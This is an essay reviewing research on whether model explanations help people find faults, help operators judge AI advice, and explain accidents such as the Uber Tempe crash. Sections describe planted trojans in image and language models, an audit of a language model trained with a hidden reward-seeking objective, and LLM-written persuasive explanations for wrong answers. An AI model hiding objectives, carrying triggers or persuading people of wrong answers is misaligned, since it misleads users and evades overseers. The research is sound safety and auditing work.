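Researchers can measure how often explanations help people find faults by planting a fault in a model and checking whether people find it. Success stories can't provide this rate, because a team that looks at a heat map and misses a fault usually has nothing to report.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with a model's predictions and attribution maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some models were sound. Others had learned from wrong labels, had lost the trained weights in their top layer, had learned to rely on the background, or were tested on breeds missing from their training data. In a related experiment, the researchers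 placed every bird against sky and every dog against bamboo, and the attributions emphasised the background.

The testers rejected the model with wrong labels, giving it median scores of 1 or 2, mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. They also rejected the model with lost weights and the one that faced unfamiliar breeds based on the models' predictions. The model that relied on the background got a median score of 2 with two of the attribution methods and 3 with the third, and some testers recommended it. Most testers said that the maps had not highlighted the part of the picture they expected, but they did not reliably treat this as a reason to reject the model. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people who know less about a task than most people know about dogs might pay more attention to the maps.

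In their next study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations help people find a fault when they know what to look for and when they don't. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, and warned only one group about possible shortcuts. Participants rated a dog-breed classifier on the same scale, with either predictions alone or one of three kinds of explanation. These were SmoothGrad, a saliency map averaged over noisy copies of the image; TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user names, such as "stripes"; and influence functions, which rank the training examples by their effect on an output. The median ratings were as follows.

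| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the participants who were warned and used TCAV clearly rejected the faulty model. Among unwarned participants, those using SmoothGrad or TCAV gave it a median rating of 3, one point lower than the sound model, while those with no explanation gave both models a 4. These explanations helped a little, but 3 is the middle of the scale and would not stop a deployment. With influence functions, the ratings did not differ between the two models.

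*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and proposes a different measure, which suggests that some post-hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. Such a score can show that an explanation contains a trace of the fault, but an engineer may still not notice it, as in the aeroplane padding example.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted a different kind of fault, the trojan, in an image classifier. A trojan is an association between a trigger in the input and a wrong output, planted during training. Four of the twelve trojans were triggered by a pasted patch, such as a smiley face, four by a visual style, such as wood grain, and four by an ordinary object. For example, the classifier might label a picture containing a fork as "cicada". Its accuracy on ordinary images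 fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

A saliency map needs an input, so it cannot show a trigger that appears in none of the available images. Even when the researchers supplied images containing the triggers, most of the 16 attribution methods they tried struggled to locate the patches better than a simple edge detector. They therefore concentrated on feature synthesis, which generates images that push the network towards a chosen output. They tested nine such methods on 1,000 people, divided into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the results of a different method, and the tenth saw the results of all nine. Each person had to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5 per cent of the time. No single method enabled people to identify more than half of the triggers, and none was generally effective for the style trojans.

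*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports better results from a follow-up contest, in which an entry beat the earlier best score of 49 per cent. Entrants were also challenged to find the triggers of four secret trojans by any means, and two of the five entries found all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Style trojans remained hard to find.

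Both fully successful entries compared the trojaned network with a clean one, and one of them listed the concepts to which only the trojaned network was sensitive. Comparison greatly narrows the search because it filters out the thousands of features that any network of this kind uses. A hospital or carmaker that trains a new model on its own data usually has no clean version to compare it with, because the suspected shortcut is in the data.

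These tests are easier than real debugging in some ways. Casper and colleagues note that planted trojans tend to be unusually strong associations. Their participants also knew there was a trigger and chose from a list, while an engineer has no list and may have no fault to find. In other ways the tests are harder. Many participants were not engineers, and they judged the pictures they were given without running experiments on the model. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that results from such set-ups might not transfer to real use. The failure rates are therefore poor estimates of how often a professional team would fail. The effect of a warning is more informative, because warned and unwarned participants worked under the same artificial conditions.

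### Hidden objectives in language models

Language models are harder to search because almost any text could be a trigger. In a 2023 contest, entrants received the outputs that planted trojans produced and had to recover the text that triggered them. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the best methods recovered about 16 per cent, roughly as much as randomly sampling sentences from text like the known triggers. The searches also found unintended triggers that produced the same outputs and were hard to tell from the planted ones. The searches were automatic and involved no human readers. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) covers a programme that developed trojan detectors for several kinds of model. It lists making a detected trojan understandable to people as a separate question from detecting it.

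In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, including things that people would not want. Reward models are programs that score a language model's answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. Their techniques included searching the training data, trying to provoke revealing behaviour, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can often label. The team that failed could query the model but had no access to its internals or training data.

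This result weakens the pessimistic reading of the earlier studies. Skilled people with time and several tools can find a fault that nobody has described to them, even in a large language model. The result doesn't show that explanations led them to the fault, since the successful teams could also search the data where it originated. The teams also knew this was an auditing exercise, which gave them a reason to keep looking when the first results seemed normal. One planted objective in one model is too little evidence to estimate a success rate, and the experiment did not test the image and sensor models common in safety-critical systems.

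### Why checking is easier than discovering

Adebayo and colleagues advise engineers who suspect that a model relies on a particular signal, such as a hospital's label, to choose images that contain it and compute the attribution for the class it would favour. TCAV also requires the user to name a concept in advance. An engineer who doesn't suspect the fault has no reason to choose those images, that class or that concept, and so may see only explanations in which the fault cannot appear.

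Whether an engineer finds a fault also depends on which images they happen to examine. If a fifth of the horse photographs carry a source tag, an engineer who looks at ten at random has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, chance of seeing no tag. With twenty photographs, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. A rare trigger is much easier to miss. If one image in 3,000 contains it, as with each patch trojan in the training data of Casper and colleagues, an engineer who examines 100 random images has about a 97 per cent chance of seeing no example. These figures assume that every heat map is faithful and that the engineer recognises the problem at once.

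Some shortcuts are also hard to see in a heat map. In tests by Adebayo and colleagues, attributions worked fairly well for detecting a visible tag but poorly for detecting a blurred background. A map that highlights the background looks much the same whether the model is responding to the blur or to the objects there. The sharpness and contrast differences in COVIDx are similarly hard to see, and so may be the scanner type that a hip-fracture model relied on, a case that Adebayo and colleagues cite.

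Whether readers recognize a fault also depends on what they know. Telling a source tag from a horse takes no special knowledge, and the asthma rule surprised people without medical training. The lower risk for patients with a history of chest pain is easier to accept, and the original project team did not notice it. Caruana (2017) asked in *Transparent ML* what other bad patterns the readable rules had missed.

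A clean explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model is sound. How weak depends on how often the explanations of a faulty model would also look clean. For illustration, suppose that one model in five has a serious shortcut, and that a general review of heat maps finds nothing wrong with 80 per cent of faulty models and 90 per cent of sound ones. After a clean review, the probability of a shortcut is

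(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.18

so the review has reduced it only from 20 to 18 per cent. Now suppose that the team suspects one particular shortcut, again with a probability of 20 per cent, and uses a targeted test that passes 10 per cent of models with the shortcut and 90 per cent of those without it. A pass reduces the probability to under 3 per cent. But it reduces it for that shortcut alone and leaves the others as likely as before.

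### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of explanations can reply that engineers should treat a heat map as a hypothesis to confirm or reject with further tests, not as a conclusion. The past successes followed this pattern. The pneumonia team asked the doctors, Lapuschkin and colleagues cut and pasted the tag, and DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers.

Engineers need the confirming step because explanations also raise false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues found that attribution maps tended to highlight the hospital tag even in models that did not rely on it. An engineer who trusted those maps would waste time on a fault that does not exist, or might discard a sound model.

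Adebayo and colleagues also supply a simple confirming test, which they used to make sure that their planted faults had worked. For a signal c and the class j that it is thought to favour, they calculate

SC = P( the model outputs j once c is added | it did not output j before )

They called a model faulty if this score was above 0.85 for any of their signals, and sound if it was below 0.1 for all of them. For example, suppose an engineer pasted a hospital's label onto 200 scans that a classifier had called healthy. If the classifier then called 180 of them cancerous, the score would be 0.9, and the engineer would have strong evidence of the fault whether or not the original heat map was faithful. An engineer who has already thought of checking the label can run this test without an explanation method.

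Confirming tests deal with the problem of false alarms, but they cannot catch a fault that nobody has suspected. Engineers can also use easier methods than explanations to decide which faults to suspect. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large user study in which attribution maps helped people no more than the most similar training images did. Casper and colleagues observe that a person with a dataset may learn as much by directly examining how the network handles it. In the COVID-19 case, anyone who knew how the teams had assembled their data could have predicted that there would be shortcuts, though not which ones.

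Explanations are most useful to a debugging team that also has other reasons to suspect particular faults. Before looking at any heat maps, the team can list ways the data might mislead a model, such as differences between hospitals, scanners, patient groups and earlier treatment decisions, and test each one directly. It can then group the heat maps for whole classes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, and show the unusual groups to subject experts. If the team finds nothing, it should record which inputs it examined and which shortcuts it tested, so that later reviewers can judge how thorough the search was.

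## Do explanations help operators know when to rely on a system?

Once a system is in use, operators have to act on its outputs one at a time. Some outputs will be wrong, however well the developers searched for faults, and operators can rarely stop to run experiments on the model. Developers often add explanations in the hope that a sensible one will reassure the operator and an odd one will raise suspicion.

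To test whether explanations help, researchers have to separate trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, which they usually measure by asking people to rate it, while reliance is behaviour, such as following the system's advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, call accepting a wrong output over-reliance and rejecting a right one under-reliance. They measure over-reliance as the percentage of wrong outputs a person accepts, so someone who accepts eight out of ten has an over-reliance of 80 per cent.

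*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. But higher trust can lead people to accept more wrong outputs as well as more right ones. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested an assistant that explained an AI's advice in conversation. Participants who reported more trust and rated the explanations as more useful rejected less of the right advice but accepted more of the wrong advice. These effects cancelled out, so the ratings did not predict how well people decided. Participants who scored higher on an objective measure of how well they understood the features tended to make better decisions.

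### When more acceptance helps and when it hurts

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. An operator who rejects an answer chooses the opposite one, so rejecting a wrong answer produces a right decision. Without explanations, operators accept 80 per cent of the right answers and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. With explanations, those rates rise to 90 and 60 per cent. Later, conditions worsen and the AI gets only 50 of 100 right, but operators accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as before.

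| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right in 80 cases:** right outputs accepted | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 12 | 8 |
| Correct decisions | 76 | 80 |
| **AI right in 50 cases:** right outputs accepted | 40 | 45 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 30 | 20 |
| Correct decisions | 70 | 65 |

The same explanations gain four correct decisions in good conditions and lose five in bad ones. In general, the share of correct decisions is

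p·a + (1 − p)(1 − w)

where p is the share of outputs that are right, a is the share of right outputs that operators accept, and w is their over-reliance. Here explanations raise a by 0.1 and w by 0.2. The change is therefore 0.1p − 0.2(1 − p), which is positive only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time.

Even in good conditions, the improvement is not what the developers hoped for. Operators with explanations catch 8 of the AI's 20 errors instead of 12, and their total of 80 is what they would have scored by accepting everything. The explanations have made them more likely to accept the AI's outputs and slightly worse at telling right ones from wrong ones, since the gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs has shrunk from 40 points to 30.

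A trial that includes only correct outputs would record the rise in acceptance from 80 to 90 per cent but miss the harm. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but acknowledges using only cases with correct advice. A stress test for this purpose has to show people wrong outputs with explanations, and report separate acceptance rates for correct and wrong outputs.

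### Experiments with wrong advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran such a test with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had systematically biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to receive image explanations with the predictions and 231 to receive predictions alone.

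The clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time when unaided. The table shows the change in their accuracy from that level, in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the interval for this difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The explanations may therefore have helped somewhat, had no effect or done slight harm. Even a gain of 7.2 points would not offset the 11.3 points that clinicians lost when they saw the biased predictions.

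The clinicians had enough information to become suspicious. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To use that information, a clinician has to notice that the highlighted area is bone, infer that the model may be responding to age, and discount a prediction that may still look reasonable for the patient. The dog-breed testers in the debugging experiments failed at a similar task.

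Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that many earlier successes with explanations came from experiments in which the AI was far more accurate than the people. In one, people asked to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 per cent of the time, the AI 87.0 per cent, and the two together 74.6 per cent. Anything that makes people accept more advice will look beneficial in such an experiment, although they would be even more accurate if they accepted all of it.

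Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers, who either judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or answered questions from a law school admission test. The AI was wrong on 8 of 50 reviews and 7 of 20 law questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer with its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted words that LIME had identified as influential. For the law questions, it was a short argument written by a researcher. About 100 people completed the task in each condition.

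On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, better than either alone. Those who also saw the highlighted words were right 88 per cent of the time, which was not a significant difference. On the other two tasks, adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence also made no significant improvement.

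Bansal and colleagues measured participants' accuracy separately for right and wrong AI advice. Explaining the AI's chosen answer raised accuracy when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the explanations lowered accuracy on beer reviews and law questions but raised it by 5 per cent on book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's errors on book reviews were easy for people to see, so participants may have learned to rely on it less. They add that other differences between the tasks may have played a part.

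They also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. As intended, participants agreed with the AI less often in the doubtful cases, but their decisions did not improve significantly. To benefit, they had to become suspicious and then find the right answer themselves. On the law questions, 63 per cent of participants who saw these explanations rated the AI's help useful, compared with 45 per cent of those who saw only its confidence. The two groups were about equally accurate, so an operator survey alone would have made the explanations look more helpful than they were.

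### The recent reviews

Later reviews of medical studies find no consistent benefit. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies that measured the effect of explanations on performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. This count ignores the studies' size and quality, but it rules out the claim that explanations reliably help clinicians. The review also found two studies in which explanations of incorrect advice lowered clinicians' trust, which is the reaction developers want.

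Study quality is a problem in this literature. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates only eight of the studies it reviews, or 15.7 per cent, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the prediction and to 88.5 per cent with the map, but the second increase was not significant. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, cites an experiment with results more favourable to explanations. It deliberately mixed correct and incorrect recommendations, and explanations helped clinicians overall to agree with the correct ones and reject the incorrect ones.

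*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from many kinds of task and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Working together improved on the better of the two when people were better than the AI, but did worse when the AI was better.

The same team has since built a pipeline of AI agents that finds studies, extracts the results and updates the analysis. Its October 2026 run covered 420 papers on generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an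 explanation (p = 0.002).

That last result is the most favourable to explanations in any of the large analyses, and it concerns the kind of AI now in widest use. But explanations could produce it mainly by making people more compliant. In the example of the 100 questions, explanations raise the score from 76 to 80 but make operators worse at catching errors. The analysis does not separate right advice from wrong, so it cannot distinguish a gain of this kind from one due to better judgement. Vaccaro and colleagues also describe the comparison as exploratory, since the studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. They checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand.

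### Explanations that are cheap to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people over-rely on AI when checking its advice takes too much effort. If reading an explanation takes about as long as doing the task, people gain little by reading it carefully. People should therefore catch more errors when the task is hard and the explanation makes checking easy.

To test this, they asked online participants to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. Participants could therefore check the answer by following the path, without searching the rest of the maze.

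In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted path reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no detectable difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. The estimated reduction was 1.74 (95 per cent credible interval 0.89 to 2.76) on the scale of the statistical model, rather than in percentage points. In an exploratory analysis, accuracy in the 50 by 50 mazes also rose.

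Whether an explanation reduced over-reliance depended on its form. When Vasconcelos and colleagues wrote the path out as a list of moves ("left, up, right"), participants accepted more wrong answers than they did with the highlighted path, and did no better than people given no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and over-reliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw this version, so the figure is tentative, but it suggests that people rarely accept an answer once they can see that it is wrong. In another experiment, with 114 people, raising the bonus for each correct maze from one cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

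This account explains much of the disagreement between experiments. In a maze task, a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right, and anyone can see a crossing. Even a heat map that faithfully shows where the model was sensitive in a lung image does not prove the model's answer, so the clinician still has to diagnose the patient. The map makes this easier only if it directs attention to something the clinician can assess, such as a thin fracture line. Highlighted words in a review have a similar limitation, since a reader must still weigh the words that the AI did not highlight.

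The maze result also depends on explanations that the researchers drew themselves, making sure that every wrong answer came with a visibly broken path. A real system might give a wrong answer with an explanation that looks sound, and a quick check would then wrongly reassure the operator. Making explanations easier to check reduces over-reliance only if the system's errors show up in what the operator checks.

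Operators can also learn from experience which outputs to doubt, if they find out how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the 74 studies behind Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 results. Most of the studies gave participants a single session and no feedback on whether their answers were correct, and the median number of cases was 30. When participants received explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When participants received both, the pair did better by an estimated 0.30, but the interval, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero, so there may be no benefit.

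This comparison rests on only 24 results with both explanations and feedback, and none of the studies deliberately varied feedback. Feedback is not sufficient either. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every answer whether it was correct, but participants improved on the AI's errors only on book reviews, where the errors were easy to see. Many operators get much poorer feedback. A clinician may never hear what happened to a patient who moved to another hospital. Trainers could partly replace the missing feedback with recorded cases whose outcomes they know, including some that the system got wrong.

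Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, such as making the user wait before seeing the AI's explanation. These reduced over-reliance significantly compared with simply showing explanations. However, as Vasconcelos and colleagues point out, they also reduced acceptance of correct advice, and participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

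Whether forcing is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. In the earlier example with 80 right outputs, cutting over-reliance from 60 to 40 per cent would gain four correct decisions, but accepting right outputs five percentage points less often would cancel that gain. If the AI were right in 50 cases, the same changes would gain ten correct decisions and lose 2.5. Forcing is therefore most useful in conditions where the system errs often, if the system or its operators can recognise those conditions.

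### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

A language model can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, including a wrong one. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied what happens when someone exploits this by changing only the wording of an explanation. Rewording an explanation, unlike technically manipulating an attribution, requires no knowledge of how the model reached its output.

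The researchers recruited 205 participants from an American university and an online labour market. Each participant saw 40 examination-style questions with an AI's answer and an explanation. Ten of the answers were correct and 30 were wrong. The researchers had a language model write explanations that varied in type of reasoning, evidence, tone and visual presentation, then removed the least convincing. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they based it on.

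Participants said they had relied on the explanation in about 65 per cent of cases. In those cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for correct ones, a difference that was not significant. Participants who relied on their own knowledge were much better at telling the answers apart, with average trust of 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for correct ones. Over all cases, trust was about 0.37 points lower for wrong answers, so participants could distinguish them from correct ones to some extent.

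Participants trusted wrong answers most when the explanation resembled expert writing. The two most effective combinations both used citations or statistics and a neutral tone, while flattery and emotional appeals were generally less effective. On easy questions, trust averaged 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for correct ones, but on hard questions participants trusted wrong answers slightly more, by 0.20 points. Trust also varied widely by subject.

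| Subject | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |

These results fit the argument about the effort of checking. A participant can test a step in a logical argument on the spot, but cannot easily look up a medical statistic. The result for medicine is worrying for safety, although the participants were not clinicians, who might have recognised some of the false claims.

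Fan and colleagues also found that ratings of wrong and correct answers differed less among the youngest participants and those with less formal education. They count people with strong initial trust in AI among the most vulnerable too, but the evidence for this is mixed. Those people rated wrong answers highly (4.61) but correct ones much higher (5.78), so they distinguished between the two better than most.

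The experiment measured stated trust, not whether participants would have acted on the advice. It also had no condition in which people saw wrong answers without an explanation, so it cannot show how much trust the explanations added. In practice, an operator would soon stop using a system that was wrong three times out of four. The study is better evidence about which kinds of wording lead people to trust a wrong answer than about how often operators would act on one.

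### Time pressure and workload

Applying these experiments to driving or remote piloting requires some inference, because checking is harder with less time and attention. The clinicians reading case descriptions and the online workers solving mazes had only one task. A driver also has to watch the road, and a remote pilot may be dealing with a radio call and a second alarm when the explanation arrives.

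Time pressure probably increases over-reliance. When participants in Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiments saw only predictions, they accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes than in easy ones, because checking took more effort. Time pressure also makes checking harder. If a pilot has eight seconds to respond and needs twelve to compare an explanation with the instruments, the pilot cannot finish the check and has to accept or reject the advice on other grounds. A convincing explanation may then do harm by reassuring a pilot who has no time to test it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* gives some support for this. It found clinicians' trust generally well matched to the AI's competence in 11 studies, but three of these still reported some over-reliance or similar biases, particularly when explanations seemed highly reassuring or time was short.

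Checking explanations can take more time than operators have, even when no single decision is urgent. An operator who receives 40 recommendations an hour and takes 20 seconds to check each explanation spends more than 13 minutes of every hour checking. If other duties leave only five minutes, most explanations will go unchecked. The operator would do better with a display that flags only low-confidence recommendations for checking, as long as the system's confidence is a good guide to its errors. Bansal and colleagues found that low confidence often went with mistakes, but their AI also made some errors with high confidence, which such a display would miss.

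Both remedies from the laboratory are harder to apply under pressure. Delaying the explanation is impractical when a car is handing control back to its driver. Explanations can still be easy to check, but the operator must be able to compare them with the world at a glance, as with a box around the object that the car is braking for. Operators can also learn a system's weaknesses in advance, so that a driver already knows, for example, that it misses cyclists at dusk and does not have to work that out from a display. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Tobias Rieger and others in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved joint performance in a dynamic control task.

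A realistic stress test therefore has to reproduce the operator's working conditions as well as the system's errors. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes a design that does much of this. In a simulation suite, physicians assessed six patients with sepsis by examining a mannequin and reviewing the data. An experimenter played the bedside nurse and asked for a prescription for the next hour. Some of the AI's recommendations were unsafe. A test of over-reliance needs to establish which outputs are wrong, and doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93 per cent of the researchers' safety ratings. Testers could run the same scenarios with and without explanations, then add a second patient or shorten the time allowed.

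Testers should also check whether operators are using the content of an explanation or just responding to its presence. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers kept the AI's recommended doses but shuffled the reasons attached to them, without telling the clinicians. If operators accept advice as readily with shuffled reasons as with the real ones, the explanation is acting as reassurance. Testers should look at individuals as well as averages, because an average improvement could hide an operator who has stopped checking altogether and who may be on duty when the system fails. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, examined how ten sonographers differed when using an AI with explanations to estimate the age of a pregnancy.

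## Can an explanation establish why an accident happened?

After an accident, people want an explanation for different reasons. Some want accountability, meaning that a person or organisation must answer for what happened. Others want to settle liability, meaning who must pay. Safety investigators want to find changes that would prevent it from happening again.

*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) discusses the Molly problem, a standard example in which an unoccupied self-driving car hits a girl who is crossing the road alone, and nobody sees it happen. The car's records may then be the only account of the collision. A safety investigator would use them to find out which change to the car or road would have saved her. A court would also need to know what the manufacturer knew about the fault and what the law required of it. Her family might want someone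 with authority over the car's design to explain why they had accepted the risk, and the car's records cannot provide that explanation.

Official safety investigators keep their work separate from questions of blame. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) notes in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that it does not assign fault and that US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. EASA says the purpose of an official aviation investigation is to prevent accidents, not to establish the responsibility of individuals.

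### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An automated driving system controlled the car, and a human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB reconstructed what happened from the system's log.

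| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | System's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
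| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

The log shows that the predictions were wrong, but investigators needed to know how the system was designed to explain why. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. Each time it reclassified the woman, it therefore ignored the positions that showed she was walking across the road. It also treated any object classified as "other" as stationary.

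A rough calculation shows how much that evidence was worth. At 5.6 seconds she was about 10 feet from the median. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the nearer through lane, about 20 feet from the median according to the road's dimensions. She had therefore covered 10 feet in 1.7 seconds, or 5.9 feet per second. At that speed she would be at

20 + 5.9 × 3.9 ≈ 43 feet

when the car arrived, and the car's lane ran from about 33 to 47 feet. Simply extending her path in a straight line would have predicted a collision almost four seconds ahead, even with the wrong label.

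Once the system recognised the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. It gave the operator no alert during that second. Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. If the system still could not avoid the collision within those limits after the delay, it would sound an alert and slow gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

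The delay is the most striking of these rules, but removing it alone would probably have changed little. Based on the logged speeds, the car would probably still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph if it had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact within the same limits. In the preceding four seconds, the system had already lost most of its chance to avoid her.

The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, the standard car also either avoided a dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

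Uber's simulation is harder to interpret because several parts of the software had changed. In the simulation, the September 2018 version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and stopped in time. But Uber had changed how the software combined sensor data, predicted paths and braked, so the result cannot show which change was responsible.

The operator told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet operators used to interact with the system. The tablet's log recorded no interaction near the time of the crash, and a streaming service's records showed a television programme playing on her phone throughout the trip. A camera inside the car showed her looking down for most of the last six seconds and looking up about one second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman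 and start braking in time.

The investigators thus relied on many kinds of evidence.

| Finding | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The system kept changing its classification of the pedestrian | Driving system's log |
| Each change discarded her earlier positions | System's design, checked against the log |
| The system delayed braking because of concern about false alarms | System's design and Uber's statement |
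| The operator was looking down | Video from inside the car |
| She was not using the tablet | Tablet's log |
| An attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash | Visits to the site, sight-line analysis and braking tests |
| Uber rarely checked whether operators were watching the road | Interviews and company records |

### What an attribution would have added

An attribution for one moment of the drive would have helped explain only the system's output at that moment. At 2.6 seconds before impact, it might have shown that laser reflections from the wheels led the system to classify the woman as a bicycle. Engineers repairing the classifier would want to know this, and NTSB's account does not settle why the system failed to classify her as a pedestrian. In one passage, the investigators attribute the failure to the absence of a crosswalk. Yet they also describe a design that could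 identify pedestrians away from crosswalks but did not predict that they would cross. Attributions for several moments could suggest whether the bicycle, her clothing or her position caused the error. Engineers could then rerun the recording, changing each in turn.

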